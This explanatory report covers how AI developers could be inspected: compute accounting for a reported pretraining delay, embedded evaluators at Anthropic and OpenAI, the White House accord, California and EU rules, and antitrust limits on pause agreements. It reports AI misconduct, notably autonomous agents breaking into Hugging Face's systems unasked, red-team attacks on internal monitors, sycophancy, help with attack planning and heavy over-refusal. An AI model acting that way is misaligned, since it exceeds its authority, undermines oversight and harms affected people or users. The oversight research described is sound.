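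Sensors could provide evidence that does not depend on the operator's records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster of chips and the outside world. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip, some of them taken while the chip did training hidden inside declared customer work. This laboratory test is useful, but verification would be harder in a data centre whose operator is trying to deceive inspectors.

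Security features inside the AI chips could reveal the most, but they are difficult to trust. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and AMD. If existing AI chips had flaws that nobody could repair, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices could be simpler and easier for both sides to examine.

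Inspectors could also question the people who do the work. The published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. All visits would be the same length, so that the employer could not tell who had reported something. Employees could check the company's declarations about their own work and report anything false. This might fail if the company involved only a few loyal people in a violation, and it will work less well as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people know what is happening.

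Inspecting code and logs raises the same secrecy problem as inspecting a warhead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a scheme suitable for road traffic data may be impractical for state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest using a computing cluster that the inspectors supply and secure, while the developer controls what information leaves it. In the strictest version, the only output is a yes or no. If human auditors had to see more, they could volunteer to work in physical isolation. Baker and colleagues credit this option to Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

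### Which nuclear tools transfer to AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes and looks for an AI equivalent of each. It judges feasibility by technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, political support and how soon the tool could be used. It discusses three tools in detail, one for each level of feasibility.

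The most feasible option is a database of public information. Twice a day, the IAEA's version collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each entry. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments.

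Krawec gave voluntary reporting a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more about their nuclear trade than their agreements require. AI companies similarly publish reports on the abilities and risks of new models, and could add incidents, known misuse and detailed test results. States must also submit an itemised list of their nuclear material. Krawec gave a low rating to the AI counterpart, a list of all the hardware that developers or data centre operators hold. No existing authority could compel them to submit one.

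The easiest of these tools, a public database, would reveal the least about a hidden violation because it contains mostly what companies have chosen to announce. Scher and Thiergart considered a chip registry highly feasible within a year, whereas Krawec gave hardware lists a low rating. The difference is that Scher and Thiergart assumed governments would cooperate and Krawec did not, so the obstacle to a registry is mainly political.

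The IAEA checks what a state declares against the agency's own inspections and information from elsewhere. This practice of comparing sources may be more useful to AI inspectors than any single tool. They could compare a developer's job logs with its cloud bills, its power use and what its staff say.

### Did Anthropic delay its next model?

Anthropic's recent delay is a good test case for this. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

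When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked how anyone could tell whether the pause was real. The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already be planning to spend those weeks on later stages of training. Another reader replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover.

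An inspector would have to check both that Anthropic did not pretrain its next model between November and January and that it would otherwise have started in November.

Both depend on what counts as pretraining, the first major stage of training, in which a model starts with random weights and learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous dataset. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse dangerous requests. Some work falls between the two, such as small trial runs or giving an existing model more text to learn from. Anthropic said that smaller-scale research would continue, so an inspector would need a threshold. A workable rule might cover any job, or group of linked jobs, that trains a model to predict text and uses more than 1% of the computing planned for the full run.

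Several kinds of record would then help:

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it could show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Anthropic and its cloud providers | When each job ran, on how many chips and with what code | The company chooses the labels |
| Checkpoints | Anthropic | Whether a new model was learning, and since when | Inspectors see only those on systems open to them |
| Power data | Data centre operators and electricity suppliers | How hard the chips were working | Permitted work uses a lot of power too |
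| Cloud contracts and bills | Anthropic and its cloud providers | How many chips it had reserved, and from what date | They show capacity more clearly than use |
| Planning documents and staff lists | Anthropic | Whether it had planned to start in November | Plans also change for ordinary reasons |

The job logs would be the best starting point. A large pretraining run typically occupies thousands of chips for weeks, reads through a huge dataset and saves checkpoints. The inspector could compare the logs with the cloud providers' own records and read the code of the largest jobs. Power data would be less useful. Even if Anthropic kept its commitment, its power use might not fall, because it could use the chips to serve customers or post-train existing models.

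Compute accounting could narrow the possibilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planned run needs 10^26 operations and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. If Anthropic had 200,000 such chips, they would provide 8.4 million chip-days over six weeks. Inspectors who confirmed that 95% of this time went to other work would have 420,000 chip-days left to explain, enough for about a seventh of the run.

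It is therefore much easier to show that a company has not finished a training run than that it has not started one. To rule out even 1% of this run, inspectors would have to account for about 99.7% of the chip-days. Sensors are unlikely to be that precise, so inspectors would have to rely on logs, checkpoints and interviews.

To check the second claim, inspectors would need documents from before the decision. A schedule with a November start and a matching reservation of chips would support Anthropic's account, as would records of staff changes. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining and related teams to safety projects. An inspector could check who moved, when, and what they worked on afterwards. A technical problem or a late delivery of chips could also have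 caused a delay, and interviews might reveal whether either did.

An inspector who could see only Anthropic's own systems could not rule out that the company had used undeclared computing or that a partner had trained a model on its behalf. Cloud providers could help rule out undeclared computing by searching their customer records, but only for the chips they own. Even an inspection of the whole company would not show whether rivals had slowed down. And if Anthropic's researchers found more efficient methods during the six weeks, the January run might catch up with the original schedule even though the company had kept its promise exactly.

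None of this suggests that the announcement was false. Outside evaluators who already work at Anthropic, as METR's staff have done, might be able to check much of it if their agreement covered job logs and planning documents. Inspectors would first want to see the highly restricted computing clusters that Mathur describes, which Anthropic has set up for its most sensitive models. But each additional person with access makes the model weights a little harder to protect.

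### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium by measuring enrichment, but an AI chip can switch from serving customers to training a prohibited model without any physical change. Chemical inspection is a closer comparison, because the same equipment can make pesticides or weapons. But computing, unlike chemical production, may leave no trace once the operator deletes the records.

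Supporters of AI inspection reply that inspectors can monitor what chips do as well as where they are. Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting chips physically. Inspectors could have operators arrange them in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. A group could still answer customers' questions in text, but it could not exchange data fast enough to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Operators could build this with existing equipment and without showing anyone their code. But it would hamper permitted work with images and video, and better methods of training across distant sites might make it useless.

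Software is also easy to copy. Stealing plutonium leaves a shortfall in the store's accounts, but copying a model leaves the original in place. This matters less for large-scale use, because running a model for millions of people, or training its successor, still takes a great many chips. But a few copies of a stolen model might be enough to cause serious harm, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous.

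Rules about AI also go out of date quickly. As algorithms improve, developers can achieve the same result with less computing, so a fixed computing limit catches fewer dangerous models each year. The IAEA took six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme to approve the Additional Protocol, whereas leading American AI companies are, by Amodei's account, rarely more than a few months apart. A treaty could leave the technical limits to a specialist body that updated them several times a year. But the companies understand the technology best, so they would have a strong influence on that body, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists capture by industry among the risks for any such institution. Baker and colleagues accept that no limit on computing or capabilities can hold forever, and see inspection as a way to understand the newest models and prepare defences before similar ones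 spread.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that an AI agency would depend on states' consent just as the IAEA does, so the comparison does hold in this one discouraging respect.

Finally, an AI inspectorate would struggle to hire the engineers it needed, who could earn several times an IAEA salary in industry. Their expertise would matter more than it does in nuclear inspections. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), inspectors must match an AI system's abilities to judge what it can do, whereas they can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who run them. The inspectorate could ease the shortage by having ordinary technicians count chips and check records, and keeping its few experts for code and model tests.

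AI systems could do some of the expert work. Baker and colleagues note that operators could erase an AI auditor's memory after it examined secret code, which is impossible with a human auditor. In 2025 they were unsure when such auditors would be reliable enough. Even a very capable one would probably come from a frontier developer, so a company under inspection would have reason to ask whether a rival had built it.

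## Outside evaluators inside AI companies: the arrangements of 2025 and 2026

No international agency inspects AI developers, so outsiders usually see inside a company only when it invites them. Since 2025 the leading American developers have invited a rival, several research groups and a consulting firm to examine their models, but none of these assessors can order a developer to change anything. Some got little more than a customer's access, while others got a desk and a company laptop.

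### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic's researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini through OpenAI's developer API. OpenAI relaxed some of the models' external safety filters, which would have blocked the tests. The researchers could not use tests that required reading a model's private reasoning.

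A version of Claude, Anthropic's model, did most of the testing. It posed as users, invented situations for the OpenAI models to respond to, and scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. When their instructions encouraged cooperation, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users plan attacks or develop spyware after a simple direct request. Overall, the reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models. Every model except o3, including both Claude models, showed some sycophancy, meaning it agreed with users and praised them too readily.

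OpenAI (2025) published its results on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 the same day, 27 August. The Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided some errors but made the models less useful.

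Each company knew that the other would publish too, which probably encouraged fairness, much as reciprocity did at Votkinsk and Magna. They also exchanged results before publishing to avoid misunderstandings. But they tested only the behavior of models already on sale, and neither examined the other's training runs or security. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so Anthropic's published results covered models that OpenAI was already replacing.

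### How METR got inside

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, described how its member companies used outside assessors. Developers could bring assessors in at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which left the choice of timing to the developers.

The nonprofit METR gradually obtained more access than most assessors. In October 2025 it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. For that review, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. In March 2026, according to METR's list of updates, one of its staff finished three weeks of attacks on part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and reported several new vulnerabilities.

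That July, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that the researchers were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

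OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report, and the two investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report. METR takes no money from the large AI companies, but its need for their permission to enter was enough to make it careful.

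On 12 September, Amodei (2026) promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess both how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. Giving them this access was the first step in a plan that also called for coordination among companies and among governments. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day.

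### The argument over publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, much as Iraq had feared that inspectors lent by governments would report back to them. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A contract seen by Reuters already required evaluators to get the company's consent before publishing confidential information.

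Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

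The companies had some reason to worry about leaks. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believed the attackers had obtained no sensitive information. But the secrets companies want to protect are often relevant to safety. For example, a company's training methods are valuable to its competitors and may also explain why its model cheats.

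Evaluators also made demands. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes another METR request from that month. For experiments on unreleased models, METR wanted roughly the access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, that an employee studying the same questions would have.

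### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced terms on 15 October that gave METR much of what it had asked for. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The French technology site Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues.

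Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models (the design of the neural network) are off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details, after an internal review, when there is a strong reason. Access to the architecture may matter because some designs would make a model harder to monitor, for instance by letting it do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

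Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly call a redaction excessive without revealing what it covers. This right to object is an important safeguard because Anthropic, the inspected party, makes the final decision on redactions, whereas the OPCW's staff make it under the chemical weapons treaty.

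Anthropic offers other evaluators less. It has three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None announced by October |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

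SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic says new evaluators must first show they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills, which is reasonable for work on biological weapons. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval both to publish its review and to move up a tier, so it has two reasons to avoid annoying the company.

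Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI firm that the consultancy Accenture bought in 2026, on simulated attacks and tests of its models' alignment and safeguards. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this first phase, although it wants evaluators to be financially independent. It says the government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Their tasks are much narrower than the role Amodei had described in September.

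| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with pre-approved staff contacts |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run |
| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
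| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

The announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo will examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

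The weakest terms concern employees. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Such an employee could therefore report a broken promise only with the company's knowledge. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues proposed inspection interviews of equal length for everyone.

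Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which would show them what employees are discussing. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms. They had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information in an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had already promised them employee-level access.

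OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Transluce is due to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 with broader access, and METR may assess OpenAI's monitoring again once they agree on the scope.

Narrow access can still produce useful findings. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and reported new vulnerabilities in October. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is now examining, and can sample saved copies of the model, test results and monitoring records. But the critics are right that this is less access than an employee has. None of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety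 commitments, which was the main purpose of embedding evaluators.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, according to a report linked in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Both run data centres where other companies train models, so their records could help an auditor find undeclared work.

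The accord calls for four layers of control at each company:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
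4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Under the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards themselves. The accord does not create a government auditor or prescribe a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, although a company that lied to customers or investors about its compliance might still violate existing laws against deception.

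On 3 December the companies and the government agreed on dates, according to a White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes. By 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards in place and "aim" to have its board committee meet. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December.

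The companies keep most of the important roles in every one of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who inspects | Who publishes | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, 2025 | The two companies | Each company, for its own staff | The other company's researchers | Each company | Nobody |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | Six METR employees | METR, subject to redactions | Nobody |
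| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Faculty's staff | Terms unsettled in October | Nobody |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR for its own work, with OpenAI supplying computing to Apollo and Transluce | The assessors' staff | The assessors, within OpenAI's limits | Nobody |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | The auditor it hires | The auditor reports to the board | The company's own board |

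### What California and the European Union can inspect

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must report to what extent it used outside evaluators. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

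California's SB 53 does not require companies to use outside evaluators, and it gives the state no right to send its own. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 relies on documents and employees instead. Companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish but must keep the unredacted versions for five years, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

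SB 53 could still make a voluntary inspection more durable. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. If Anthropic wrote METR's access into its framework, it would have to publish and explain any amendment that withdrew that access.

In a lawsuit, a court can order an AI company to hand over internal messages that no invited assessor is allowed to see. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But lawsuits usually come after the damage, and they can take years.

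The EU's AI Act comes closer to a real power of inspection. It covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, which it presumes of any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents from developers. If the documents are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order the company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

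The Commission chooses these experts, so the developer cannot pick a lenient one. But they investigate particular models and problems and do not work permanently inside the company. The rules also focus on models that a company puts on the European market, so a model used only for the company's own research may not be covered. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also agreed, with some exceptions, to use independent evaluators, but they choose those evaluators themselves.

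### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Anthropic makes the same comparison, arguing that regulators place examiners inside large banks because those banks know their own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners have legal powers.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | US national banks |
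|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspectors | The law provides for none | The European Commission | A federal regulator |
| What the authorities can demand | Reports and incident notices | Documents, model access and source code | Access to all the bank's affairs and sworn answers from its staff |
| Who pays | No inspection to pay for | The EU budget | Banks, through compulsory fees |
| Main sanctions | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal from the market | Fines, orders, removal of managers and closure |
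| Who sees the findings | The public sees redacted company reports | Mainly the Commission and the company | The regulator and the bank |

In the United States, obstructing a bank examination can be a crime. If Anthropic refused METR access to a folder, METR could only complain and report the refusal. But METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are mostly secret. Examiners can do without publicity because their agency can order a bank to change. METR has no other way to put pressure on a company, so losing control over publication would weaken it far more than it would weaken a bank examiner.

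Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag that the comparison with bank examiners counts against Anthropic. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. Krell argued that six people with an employee's access would also receive an employee's volume of documents and would miss things while trying to keep up. He still preferred the arrangement to nothing and wanted the number of evaluators to grow as the models became more capable.

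Six evaluators do not seem so few when compared only with a company's headcount. In 2012 the main regulator of national banks had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, which employed roughly 260,000 people. That is one examiner for every 4,000 employees, a ratio six evaluators would match in a company of 24,000. But in an AI company, software agents produce much of the material that evaluators have to read. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

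The arithmetic of random site visits also applies to evaluators inside a company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes 1,000 safety-related decisions in a quarter, three of which break its commitments, and that six evaluators can examine 100 at random. They have about a 27% chance of examining at least one of the three. A tip from an employee could lead them directly to a violation. Anthropic's instruction to its staff to talk freely may therefore improve detection more than several extra evaluators would, and OpenAI's list of approved contacts could weaken it correspondingly.

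Large teams with legal powers also fail. The 65 examiners did not stop JPMorgan's London traders from losing about $6 billion in 2012. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. Its supervisors had detected many of its weaknesses and had the authority to act, but they did not use that authority forcefully enough in time. Giving METR the powers of a bank examiner would help only if someone were willing to use them against a very valuable company.

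### Should developers hire their own assessors?

Critics of these arrangements usually object first that the companies choose who examines them. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that developers' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics doubt METR's independence because METR and Anthropic both have ties to the same AI safety movement. METR receives free access to companies' models, but it has also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it has little need for Anthropic's money. Shared beliefs about the dangers of AI seem more likely to make METR look hard for problems than to make it hide them. They might also lead it to exaggerate what it finds, which is a good reason to have evaluators with different views. Commercial ties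 are a more ordinary risk. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down.

There is good evidence from outside AI that how auditors are hired affects what they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not isolate the effect of who chose the auditor. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a model's tendency to deceive.

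Public regulators can have the same problem when companies can choose among them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some American lenders could switch federal regulators by changing their legal status. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the lenders it supervised, and Washington Mutual alone paid more than a tenth of its budget. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency. A fund for AI evaluators would therefore need fees that don't depend on whether companies like the evaluators' work.

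Proposals for auditing standards have mostly focused on what auditors should do. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest resembled the limited outside testing of the time, and the highest would be strong enough to support an international treaty. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published in May, recommends ways to design tests that give valid results. In September OpenAI added that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest.

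Such standards would make reports easier to compare and expose an assessor who skipped an important test. But if the signatories of the White House accord write the standards, the companies under inspection will decide what counts as a good inspection. Clear standards also would not protect a critical assessor from losing the next contract. In November, Amodei went further and called for legislation on both auditing and embedded evaluators.

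The best argument for letting developers choose their evaluators is speed. METR's team was inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's promise, whereas a law and a new agency would probably take years. METR also knew the company's systems from its earlier reviews, and few people outside the AI companies have the necessary skills. In the same collection of comments as Krell's, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. A government that banned such arrangements while setting up a better system would lose a useful source of information.

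A law could take the choice of assessor away from the companies and still use the existing evaluators. A public body could license METR, Apollo and others, assign them to developers for fixed terms and pay them from a compulsory levy. Developers could object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest, but they would have to give reasons before the work began, and the public body could reject them. That would limit the kind of pressure Iran put on the IAEA by withdrawing its acceptance of experienced inspectors. The evaluators would also need a legal right to speak to employees privately, because under the present terms each company decides whether they can.

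## Proposals for inspection of AI developers by rival companies and states

A public body that assigned evaluators to AI companies could evaluate only those under its own country's laws, and these companies would worry that competitors elsewhere were advancing faster without such checks. Employees of the leading American developers raised this problem on 28 July 2026 in a short statement called Pacing the Frontier. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reports that they included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The software developer Simon Willison puts the number of signatories at 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

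The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting, although all would do better if they cooperated. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies therefore wanted neutral, government-backed rules that could be used to verify a slowdown and would bind everyone at once.

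There are proposals for companies, two rival governments or a large group of states to run such a system:

| Design | Who has seats | Who opens up to inspection | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies together | Developers in democratic countries | The same developers | The developers, or an auditor or regulator they accept |
| Two states | The United States and China | The leading AI companies in both | The two governments |
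| Many states | Every country that joins | The largest computing sites, wherever they are | Automatic triggers open inspections, but the rules for judging findings are unsettled |

### Amodei's second step

The plan that Amodei published in September began with embedded evaluators. In its second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, gives the example of a developer whose model could break into software by itself at a certain success rate. The developer would have to obtain specified safety certifications before training the model further or releasing it. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI.

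Amodei calls the embedded evaluators in his plan the key to verifying any commitment about pace. Each company would rely on their reports on the others, so Google, for example, would not have to send engineers into OpenAI. The companies would still need someone to decide whether a model had passed a checkpoint. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a new industry body to set safety standards, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body in July.

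Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have worked out a pause agreement in more detail. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how it would work:

1. Assessors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to contain it.
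5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. No company could choose a more lenient auditor. The auditor would have more power than any current evaluator, because a failed test at one company would stop work at its competitors.

### The antitrust obstacle

American law lets a company slow down on its own, as Anthropic did in November, but an agreement with competitors to do so is legally riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, whatever the justification. A standard example is an agreement among competitors to limit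 output, and a court might see a pact to delay new models as one.

A safety argument could fail even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside any transaction, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that leniency.

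Inspection makes the legal problem worse because the measures that make a pause more likely to hold also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. This is true whether the companies commit to the pause, notify one another, verify compliance or punish defectors. Felstead considers a pause with a shared auditor easier to defend, since the companies have no contract with each other, though it could still look like a joint restraint.

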